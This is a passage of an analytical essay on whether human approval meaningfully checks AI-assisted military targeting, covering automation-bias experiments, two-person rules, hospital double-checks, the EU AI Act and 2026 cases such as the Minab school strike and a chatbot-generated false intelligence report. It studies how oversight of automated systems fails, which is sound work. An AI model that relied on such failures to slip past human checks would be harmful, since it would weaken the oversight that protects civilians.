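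The high rate of apparent aversion in the West Point study almost certainly includes people whose first answer was already right. The study reports that both cadets and the public rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The public's 1,592 trials are about as many as 702 people would produce in five easier rounds if AI advice came up 45% of the time, which leaves no room for removing trials in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If half of the advice was correct, the 45% also implies that people didn't switch after about nine in ten pieces of correct advice, which is much easier to believe if most of them already had the right answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin caution that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

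The cadets' opinions are better evidence that they were wary. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, by 7 percentage points, whereas the public agreed by a margin of 27 points. Yet the cadets were also more positive than the public about AI's benefits and less likely to find it sinister. Their caution was specifically about accuracy, which is arguably the right kind of caution for an operator.

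Participants expressed distrust more explicitly in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in ethical military decisions. They often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none of those with the robot adviser described following it blindly. One called it "useful for intel" but said it shouldn't be trusted much for advice. These are participants' own accounts of their reasoning, so they don't establish how much the robot influenced them.

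The remark about intelligence matters here because a targeting cue mixes factual and moral questions. An operator may refuse to let a machine decide whether a strike is worth the risk to bystanders, yet accept without question its label of the object as a launcher. Her refusal to defer on the moral question would then not protect against a wrong label.

### How far students and volunteers can stand in for crews

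Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the general public partly by saying they had no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently. Their later study with Samotin casts doubt on this, since the public switched to wrong AI advice more than twice as often as the cadets did.

It is not clear why. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education helped, but say they can't prove it. The public sample came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, while the cadets took it in 2025 at a single American academy. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed it, for a small amount of course credit, and they may have been the more conscientious ones. The gap remained after adjustments for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, so the cause was something else or something the survey measured poorly.

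The cadets also differed from crews in that they had basic military training but had not spent months at a console with a particular weapon. The radiology studies suggest that long practice at reading the same kind of image gives protection, at least on some tasks. Whether a crew has that protection depends on how the service trains and posts its people. The US Army was moving Patriot soldiers on before they became expert, so some of them may have been more like the moderately experienced readers than the very experienced ones.

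Other differences between the laboratory and the field could move the rate in either direction. The volunteers in the aircraft and drone studies gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, which may have made them readier to defend it, whereas an operator often sees the label and the picture together. The volunteers were also not under fire, and no commander was waiting for them to agree. But they had little skill and nothing to lose by a mistake, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to how armed forces identify targets. A programme would therefore have little more justification for applying the cadets' low figure to its own operators than for applying the students' high one.

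The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, but a crew may use the same system for months, long enough to learn from it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people classified patterns with help from an AI that made systematic errors. People who had used the AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and extended the same bias to ambiguous patterns. An operator could learn a classifier's systematic errors in this way and then approve its wrong cues even after looking carefully and making up her own mind. An error rate measured before she first used the system would not include these errors.

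## Whether a second approver adds a second check

If one operator approves too many wrong cues, an obvious remedy is to require a second person's approval. The best-known model is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which requires two authorised people to act or agree before a critical action. Hospitals use a similar rule for giving medicines, and the European Union's law on AI includes one.

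### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) sets out a rule meant to stop anyone working alone from making a mistake or doing something unauthorised with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Units that work with the weapons set up no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must have passed reliability vetting, completed safety training and learned the task's safety requirements. Each must also be able to detect promptly when the other makes an error or does something unauthorised. A guard who doesn't know what a technician is supposed to be doing therefore doesn't count as the second person. One permitted exception is an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the weapon's security.

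For launches from missile silos, the hardware also enforces the rule. *Two-man rule*, an entry on the nuclear-weapons website President and the Bomb, explains that two keys must turn within a short interval and are too far apart for one person to reach both.

The main threat is one person acting wrongly or without authority. An older Department of Defense directive on nuclear safety requires measures against both accidental launches and deliberate unauthorised ones. A later department document bars people with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how someone might bypass a weapon's protections against unauthorised detonation. A saboteur with that knowledge could do the most damage, and a partner without it might not notice in time.

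Two people are a strong defence against this threat. The second person has a standard to judge by, because both know the correct procedure and a departure from it is visible. Disloyalty is also rare, and one person's disloyalty doesn't usually make a partner disloyal. If one person in 10,000 would attempt an unauthorised launch, pairing people at random would put two of them together about once in 100 million pairs. (The figure is hypothetical, and it would be much too optimistic if disloyal people could choose their partners.)

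The rule does not protect against two people who believe the same false report. Under a Department of Defense instruction, the President is the sole authority for using US nuclear weapons, so a launch crew checks whether an order is genuine, not whether the President had good reasons for it. If the President ordered a launch because of a false warning of attack, the order would be genuine, and both officers would turn their keys without either seeing the other do anything wrong.

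When two weapon operators approve firing on a crane truck labelled "missile launcher", each sees a colleague correctly following the procedure. According to US Central Command, three Patriot units shared one error near Karbala in 2003. That could have happened without anyone in those units being disloyal or careless.

### What a second approval does to the number of wrong engagements

The invented campaign had 10,000 cues, of which 100 were wrong. An operator who approved 5% of the wrong cues would leave 5 wrong engagements. If a second operator with the same error rate also had to approve, multiplying the rates would give 0.25%, or one wrong engagement in every four such campaigns.

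That multiplication needs two separate assumptions. Both operators must be as accurate on wrong cues as they are on other invalid objects, and the second must be no more likely to err on the cues that the first has already wrongly approved. In general,

chance that both approve a wrong cue = chance that the first approves it × chance that the second approves it given that the first did.

The nuclear industry's formula for high dependence, (1 + n)/2, raises a 5% error rate to 52.5%. It can describe an operator's dependence on the cue, the second operator's dependence on the first, or both. The last row of the table covers shared evidence instead. In that row, half of the wrong cues look exactly like valid targets in the data everyone uses, and each operator independently misjudges 5% of the rest.

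| How the errors are linked | Wrong engagements with one approver | With two |
|---|---|---|
| No link to the cue or between the operators | 5 | 0.25 |
| No link to the cue, but the second operator depends highly on the first | 5 | 2.6 |
| Both depend highly on the cue, with no further link between them | 52.5 | 27.6 |
| Both depend highly on the cue, and the second also depends highly on the first | 52.5 | 40.0 |
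| Half of the wrong cues look valid in the shared data | 52.5 | 50.1 |

In the fourth row, the cue alone would lead the second operator to approve 52.5% of wrong cues, and the first operator's approval raises that to about 76%. She still stops about 12 wrong engagements. That may be worth having, but a safety argument that credited her with a twentyfold reduction would be badly wrong. In the last row, she stops between two and three. Adding more approvers with the same data could never reduce the total below 50.

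A second veto also loses valid engagements. If each operator independently refuses 5% of valid targets, the second refuses about 470 of the 9,405 that the first let through. In the first row of the table, she stops 4.75 wrong engagements, so her veto loses 99 valid engagements for each wrong one it stops, compared with 5.2 for the first operator's veto. The ratio is higher because the first veto has already removed most of the wrong cues.

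### Crews that followed the same wrong directive

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were as likely as the individuals to follow an automated directive that other information on the display contradicted.

In the research Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, 96 of the 144 students worked in crews of two and 48 worked alone. They flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to track a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. An automated aid told them when to press certain buttons. They were told that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right. Six times, the aid gave a wrong directive, for example by announcing that a gauge had entered its red zone when it hadn't.

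On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives, and having a crewmate made no statistically significant difference. Skitka doesn't give separate averages for crews and individuals. If crewmates had erred independently and either could have prevented a mistake, the overall average would imply roughly 3.9 errors for individuals and 2.6 for crews. With 48 in each group, the experiment would very probably have detected a gap that large, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

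The co-pilots had less power than a second approver would. Only the pilot pressed the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a mistake had to speak up in time. Co-pilots also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. A second approver with her own consent switch and no other task might catch more mistakes. On the other hand, both students could see a completely reliable gauge that contradicted the aid, which is better evidence than most weapon operators have.

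In 2001, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published a companion study of professional two-pilot crews in a NASA simulator. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in those crews too. The study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it can't show whether the second pilot prevented any errors. But it does count against the idea that two trained professionals will reliably catch what one might miss.

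### Less effort when somebody else is checking

Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. In a 1989 experiment that Skitka cites, people watched for brief flashes on a computer screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether the same thing happens when people monitor a machine. In two experiments, participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system. Some worked alone and others had a partner on the monitoring task. Those with partners expected either an evaluation of the team only or feedback on their own performance.

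Participants who expected to be evaluated only as a team made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than those who worked alone. Even when Cymek combined both partners' results, the team did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, they checked about as well as people working alone, and two people together found more failures than one.

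Loafing may not fully explain the lost advantage. Suppose a person working alone finds 60 failures in 100, and loafing reduces this to 45 for each partner. If one partner's misses are independent of the other's, together they should still find about 70. A 25% drop in what each partner finds cancels the benefit only if people working alone find about 89% of failures or more. If Cymek's participants found fewer than that when working alone, partners must have tended to miss the same failures, presumably because some were harder to spot.

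*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes an earlier experiment at the Technical University of Berlin with similar results. Researchers told some participants that a crewmate would monitor the same automated process in parallel. These participants cross-checked less than those who weren't told this, and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. They also cross-checked less than a third group, who were told the same thing but expected feedback on their individual results.

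People may relax in the same way when the earlier checker is a machine. Gizmodo reports a later study by Cymek's group in which workers inspecting circuit boards found fewer defects if they had heard that a competent robot had already inspected the boards. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who felt that the automated aid had taken over responsibility for a task tended to follow more of its wrong directives. (That is a correlation, so it may be that following the aid led them to feel less responsible.)

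A weapon operator may therefore loaf even when she works alone, because the classifier has already looked at the object. The second approver has even more reason to relax, since a machine and a trained colleague have both accepted the target. The first operator may also check less carefully when she knows that somebody else will check the target after her, an effect that no row in the table includes.

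### The pull of rank

A second person may notice an error and still say nothing if the first person outranks her. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 14 studies, notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a dose that a senior nurse has prepared. The Navy's investigation of the 2024 USS Gettysburg shootdown similarly blamed a lack of "forceful backup" among the cruiser's crew.

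The order in which people answer therefore matters under a consent rule. If a commander says the object is a launcher and then asks a sergeant to confirm it, the sergeant's agreement may reflect obedience more than anything on the screen. If the sergeant has to record an answer first, the commander can still overrule that answer but can't influence it.

Pairing people of equal rank removes the fear of contradicting a superior, but it may make their errors more alike. The nuclear industry's guidelines treat similar training, status and responsibility as reasons to assume greater dependence. Two sergeants who learned to recognise launchers from the same pictures on the same course may well mistake the same truck for a launcher.

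### Double-checks in a children's hospital

Double-checking is routine in hospitals, so researchers can watch how people do it in thousands of cases. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses at an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

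Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The observers counted a check as "primed" if one nurse shared information that might influence the other, such as the answer to a calculation.

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Compliance was excellent if measured only by whether two nurses took part, but almost none of the checks were independent. This was despite the presence of an observer, which might have been expected to make the nurses follow the policy more carefully than usual.

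Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors where the policy required a double-check. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data were consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. So the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from primed checks. It included only 36 independent checks, too few to establish whether independence would have helped.

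The result was better when nurses chose to double-check, which they did for 416 of the 1,577 doses where the policy didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a second look has a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something to check. But the nurses who ask may also be more careful, and would make fewer errors anyway. The estimates for required and chosen checks are also uncertain enough that the true effects could be the same.

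The checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours of work per 1,000 doses. A planned strike can usually wait that long for a second approval, but a crew defending a ship against missiles can't. A second approver with only a few seconds has little choice but to rely on the first.

There is little other evidence that independence makes the difference. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 review for their report that independent checks have caught more dosing errors than checks influenced by the first nurse. Elsewhere, they report that none of the studies in that review analysed error rates separately by type of check, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. The case for independent checks in hospitals therefore rests largely on the sound argument about shared errors and on the weak results from primed checks.

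Hospital records can also make double-checking look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues describe a US rehabilitation unit that gave nurses stickers to co-sign for insulin doses. The share of doses with a documented double-check rose from 35% to 72% in about four weeks. Nurses may have checked more doses, or only signed for more of them. A weapon system's log of two consents is similarly limited, because it doesn't show whether one person had heard the other's answer before giving their own.

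### Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires a two-person check meant specifically to catch a machine's mistakes. It applies to remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance), for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with a passport photo.

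The Act doesn't define "separately". On a natural reading, each person has to verify the match herself, so one can't just countersign after the other has examined it. But the article doesn't require the two to use different evidence or to hide their answers from each other. The Act's preamble allows one of them to be the person operating the system, and suggests that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Two officers who looked in turn at the same blurred photograph next to the same suggested name could arguably comply, though they would tend to make the same errors.

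On a stricter reading, if the second officer can see that the first has confirmed the match, her check is primed in Westbrook's sense, and it is doubtful whether she has verified anything separately. An organisation that wanted to be safe under either reading would hide the first officer's answer until the second had recorded hers.

The duty does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and authorities in these areas are among the most likely users. It also isn't in force yet, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for this type of system to 2 December 2027.

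The Act doesn't cover military targeting, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. A police force may eventually need two people to confirm a face match before it stops somebody in the street, but the Act imposes no such duty on an army that uses similar software to choose whom to attack. Armed forces could still adopt the rule voluntarily, and other law governs their attacks, but a weapons programme can't cite Article 14(5) in its safety argument as a requirement it has met.

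### When a second person helps

A second approver adds most when she knows something that the first doesn't. Suppose the first operator relies heavily on the cue and would leave 52.5 wrong engagements out of 100 wrong cues. If the second works from her own evidence, hasn't seen the cue or the first operator's answer, and approves 5% of the wrong cues, the total falls to 2.6. Most of that reduction comes from her, since her veto alone would leave 5. So if a programme can give separate evidence to only one person, it should require her consent before the weapon can fire.

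A colleague with the same picture may still spot a visible crane hook that the first operator overlooked, especially if she examines the picture before learning what anyone else thinks. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second nurse check the dose against the original order before looking at the first nurse's work. They also suggest software that lets each nurse enter a calculation separately and flags any difference. A targeting display could similarly collect each operator's answer without showing it to the other, and prevent firing if the answers differ.

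Each approver should also expect to find out how well she did personally. In Cymek's experiments, this expectation was enough to restore the advantage of having two people. Such feedback is harder to give in combat, where nobody may ever learn whether a target was valid, but trainers can provide it by planting wrong cues.

Training can help too, depending on its wording. In Skitka's crew experiment, participants who had learned about automation bias and how to prevent it still followed 2.59 of the six wrong directives on average (43%), compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary instructions. Neither telling participants that they must verify every directive nor adding the word "Verify" to each one significantly reduced the errors.

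Finally, the second person has to be available. Zhao and colleagues describe a neonatal intensive care unit in Malaysia that retrained its nurses and introduced a standard procedure for giving medicines. The share of dose calculations that a colleague countersigned or checked fell from 79% to 5%, mainly because no second nurse was free and people didn't want to interrupt busy colleagues. A US children's hospital wanted two people to check the programming of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs at a set rate. It gave staff regular feedback and made the second check part of the safety pause before each procedure. Checking by two people rose from 0% to 90% with no significant delays, and caught four programming errors before they reached a patient.

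## Human review of AI-assisted targets in Gaza and Iran

An approver in a headquarters can rarely see the target herself. She works from a file on a building or a person that other people mostly prepared. Analysts filled in a database, sometimes years earlier. People or software chose which entries she would see, and somebody wrote them up in a standard format. If any of that work is wrong, everyone who reads the file can share the error before anyone asks for her consent.

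Reporting on the wars in Gaza and Iran describes errors that arose in each of these ways. The evidence is weaker than for the Patriot shootdowns, where official boards published summaries, because much of it comes from anonymous officials and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the deadliest case.

### Lavender and the choice of people to review

Lavender is an AI system that the Israeli military used to identify Hamas targets for bombing in Gaza. In 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that early in the war, personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender despite evidence that it erred as much as 10% of the time (summarized in Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). The Israeli military says its analysts examine targets independently.

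The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an analyst can be independent either by making up her own mind or by using evidence that the system didn't have. If she makes up her own mind using the same evidence as the system, she avoids deferring to it but can still be misled by errors in that evidence.

Shared evidence is probably a bigger problem with people than with vehicles. An operator may see the hook on a crane truck, but membership of an armed group isn't visible in a picture. An analyst has to infer it from records, such as whose phone contacted whom, and a system like Lavender presumably uses the same kind of records. If a phone has changed hands and no record shows it, an analyst could study the file for an hour and reach the same wrong answer as the system.

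When real targets are rare, a small error rate can produce many false identifications, as with Patriot and the many friendly aircraft over Iraq. If 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 belong to an armed group, and a system lists all of them plus 0.1% of the rest, 99 of the 1,099 people listed are civilians, or 9%. An analyst who has heard that the system is "99.9% accurate" on civilians could trust a name on the list far too much, because she sees only the names the system picked out.

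Somebody must have checked at least some of Lavender's identifications against better evidence to estimate an error rate. So contrary evidence probably existed for the people in that sample who were misidentified, though not necessarily in time to save them. The overall error rate is much less useful to a reviewer than that evidence, because she can't tell from it which names are wrong. She could use the rate to justify demanding more evidence before approving anyone, but with only the file in front of her, she can't refuse just the tenth who were misidentified.

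How much the human review achieved depends on how often reviewers approved cues without checking them. If a tenth of 10,000 cues are wrong, approving everything produces 1,000 wrong engagements. Suppose reviewers approve 80% of the cues without looking, judge the rest from separate evidence, and approve only 5% of the wrong ones among those. There would still be 810 wrong engagements. Both accounts of the review could then be accurate, since the military could point to 2,000 independent examinations while +972 described a rubber stamp.

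### A school in the database as a naval site

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International put the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. President Trump at one point blamed Iran. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

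The school building had once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the compound was built sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times. By the time of the strike, the school had its own website and was active on social media.

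In 2019 a US intelligence analyst who had noticed the changes entered a remark in a digital intelligence tool, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. The tool was not linked to the official database that the US uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. People reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but none of them updated the database.

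The missing link between the two systems explains why the 2019 remark was not acted on, but not why the later reviews changed nothing. Perhaps the later reviewers also noticed the school but recorded it in the wrong place. Or perhaps they opened an image labelled as a naval facility, saw a new wall and took it for part of the facility. In that case they deferred to a label, much as people in the experiments did, except that a person had written this one. No public evidence supports either explanation.

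Outdated records were a known weakness. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Some of the US target data on Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

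Insiders at first disagreed about what the record called the building. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post story in which one person said the building was on the target list as a factory. A second person knew of an arms depot on the list in the same area and couldn't say whether US forces had confused the two. These accounts date from March, less than two weeks after the strike, so later accounts about a naval facility are probably better informed.

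### What the Maven system contributed

The US planned its strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System, a program from the data company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

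Public evidence does not show that Maven or any other AI system nominated the school as a target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether one had, and Military Times reported later that month that they had received no official explanation.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials blame people for the strike. They say the compound had probably been on a list that the US compiled over decades, and that the people who maintain such lists missed the school or failed to record it. Software doesn't need to nominate a building that is already on the list, though it could still have raised the building's priority.

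Other reports give AI a larger role in the campaign without tying it to the school. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, an Anthropic language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the school was one of them. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Officials told the paper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

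Maven can make mistakes of its own. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures apply when Maven labels something in a new image, so they have little bearing on Minab if the label there came from an old record.

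Pentagon investigators later concluded that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Some military personnel expected Maven to pick out inconsistent or outdated intelligence, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's longer reconstruction from September, and this may be the form the over-reliance took. Palantir disputes that its software was at fault and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, although it has since added functions to Maven that look for them.

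If some users did expect this of Maven, they may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, which would be an error of omission. The assumption behind Patriot was the reverse, that operators would make up for the software's mistakes. So "humans, not AI" and "over-reliance on AI" can both be true, because people created the wrong entry and others may have looked at it less critically, thinking a program had already checked it.

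### Successive reviews of one record

Before the launch, the proposed target passed through intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeteers (the staff who develop targets and match weapons to them), legal advisers and commanders, according to The New Indian Express. Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage.

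If five reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of noticing the school, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. But a reviewer can add to that protection only if she checks whether the target has been classified correctly. A lawyer who asks whether the US may attack an enemy naval facility in wartime will correctly answer yes, and a targeteer can correctly choose a missile for a two-storey building. Neither task requires them to find out that the building is a school.

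The imagery specialists had the best chance of catching an error. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people recheck that the targets are legitimate, according to Albergotti's sources. A reviewer who notices an anomaly would commonly send the target for computer analysis, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel for changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab. Without an older image beside the current one, reviewers had little reason to doubt the label.

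The computer comparison could have helped most when no one had noticed a change, but under this procedure it started only after someone had become suspicious. A reviewer who accepted the label therefore also prevented the only check that could have found a change she had missed.

Under US doctrine, a commander may also ask for target vetting, an optional check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command, which ran the war, did review targets beforehand, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether that review included formal vetting.

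Specialists in preventing civilian harm might also have helped, because they start from a different question. An officer who asks which civilians live, work or study near a naval base may well find a school's website. But the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team of these specialists from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the strike site beforehand.

After negotiations with Iran collapsed, planners had a few days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Comparing old and new images of every target would have been a lot of work, but perhaps possible. Assuming 15 minutes each, 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. It is unclear whether Central Command could have found 25 qualified people that week. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the original Maven project, said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to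 fill targeting jobs.

### Warnings that commanders reportedly set aside

In July, CNN cited three people familiar with the decisions, who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts that intelligence on Iranian targets was years out of date and needed checking again. Commanders who wanted to move quickly set the alerts aside, according to the summary in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. This points to a different failure from shared evidence. If the 2019 remark had been the only sign of the school, Minab would have been a case of shared evidence, and no amount of care by the approver could have helped.

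US officials neither confirmed nor denied this account. The evidence that could have contradicted the classification is listed below, with the basis for each claim.

| Contrary evidence | Where it was | Could it reach the approvers? | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's remark of 2019 | An intelligence tool with no link to the targeting database | Only if somebody searched that tool | Unnamed people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry |
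| A wall, a separate entrance and playground markings | Satellite images from several years | Yes, if somebody compared recent images with older ones | Amnesty and news organisations, from the images; unnamed officials |
| The school's website, social media and an entry in business listings | The public internet | Yes, through a search | Reuters, from its own investigation |
| Alerts that target records were out of date | The target-development platform | They reportedly did, and commanders went ahead | Three unnamed sources, through CNN |

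Most of this evidence was outside the shared record but easy to find. The approvers needed only a reason to look for it, not an informant in Minab or better satellite images. An alert about old data is such a reason, even though it doesn't mention a school.

The commanders have a partial defense. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, so the alerts may have covered a large share of the list. Warnings on most entries would do little to identify the bad ones, and refusing every target with a warning could have ruined the operation. Analysts reportedly updated mobile and more threatening targets first. This was sensible up to a point, because a missile launcher can move within hours and kill US troops if planners lose track of it. But the use of a fixed building can also change completely.

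If CNN's sources are right, the software gave a correct warning at this step and people with authority overrode it. As with the *Vincennes*, the human decision made the outcome worse than it had to be, given the data on the screen. Having an approver who never followed automated advice would not have made this step safer.

CNN's account is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that confidence in the classification stayed high throughout. Both may be accurate if reviewers were confident in the label while the platform showed, elsewhere on the screen, how old the label was. Different people may also have seen different things. The full inquiry should be able to resolve this, since investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike.

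### An inquiry that remains unpublished

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's usual damage assessment had indicated that the US was responsible. In the third stage, analysts review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence, which would show what contrary evidence existed and when. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. A US official replied that a separate inquiry, led by an officer from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it. One of Cohen's sources said the two could have run at the same time.

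The inquiry's findings went to Central Command in April. In mid-October, The Straits Times reported that Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, though others said it had been nearly complete for months. Trump has said he doesn't think a conclusive report is possible.

Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had carried out the strike and committed a war crime, citing a failure to take feasible precautions to verify that the target was military. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in the story, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof at a trial. But the conclusion is consistent with the satellite images and the school's website, which anyone can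 check without relying on a leak.

The visible changes at the site and US responsibility for the strike are therefore well supported. The accounts of the 2019 remark, the ignored alerts and the reviewers' confidence come from unnamed people describing an inquiry that the public can't read.

### A chatbot's answer in a standard report

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and that Central Command did not immediately comment.

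Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays CNN's account of the error. It began when an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

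Commanders received a report that looked like any other and treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that an AI chatbot had produced its contents and misidentified the ship's cargo, and they called off the boarding.

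In this case too, there was contrary evidence, in the material that the chatbot had misread. It eventually reached the people in charge because somebody went back to that material instead of rereading the report. The reason for this closer look is not public. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed what the cargo was or which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation.

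To Keating, the incident appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but the public account doesn't show whether the analyst had any evidence against the chatbot's answer, or would have reached another conclusion without it. The commanders couldn't have given too much weight to a machine's advice, because they didn't know that a machine had given any. They trusted a colleague's report, as commanders have to do all the time, and a course on the weaknesses of AI would not have given them a reason to doubt this one in particular.

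The catch is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how often such errors get through. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, and that the services had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets. One building among more than 1,000 targets on the first day of a war also probably gets much less scrutiny than a boarding that could start a conflict with China.

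### How a claim loses its origin

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of the data behind it.

Knowing a claim's origin helps an approver decide what to check. Suppose, using invented figures, that she receives 1,000 reports. Analysts wrote 900 from the original material, and 1% of those (9) are wrong. The other 100 began as chatbot answers that nobody verified, and 20% of those (20) are wrong. If each report shows how it began, she can check the 100 from chatbots first and find 20 of the 29 errors. Without that information, checking 100 at random would find about three.

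The standard format makes things worse because readers trust the chatbot's answer as they would the analysts' own work. A commander who has found such reports reliable for years has good reason to trust the next one if people still produce it the same way. If a second office repeats the claim in its own report, the commander may also mistake one source for two. According to US Central Command, the Patriot units near Karbala made that mistake, but nobody has reported it in the case of the Chinese ship.

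A claim can become separated from its source even when no AI is involved. In a letter that Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026) published in July, the senator wrote that the Minab school had been on "lists of verified targets". If the military's lists used the word "verified", an approver would have learned that somebody had once checked the entry, but not who, when, or from what images. After the strike, a person familiar with it told The Washington Post that there was at first "some confusion on why it was on the target list".

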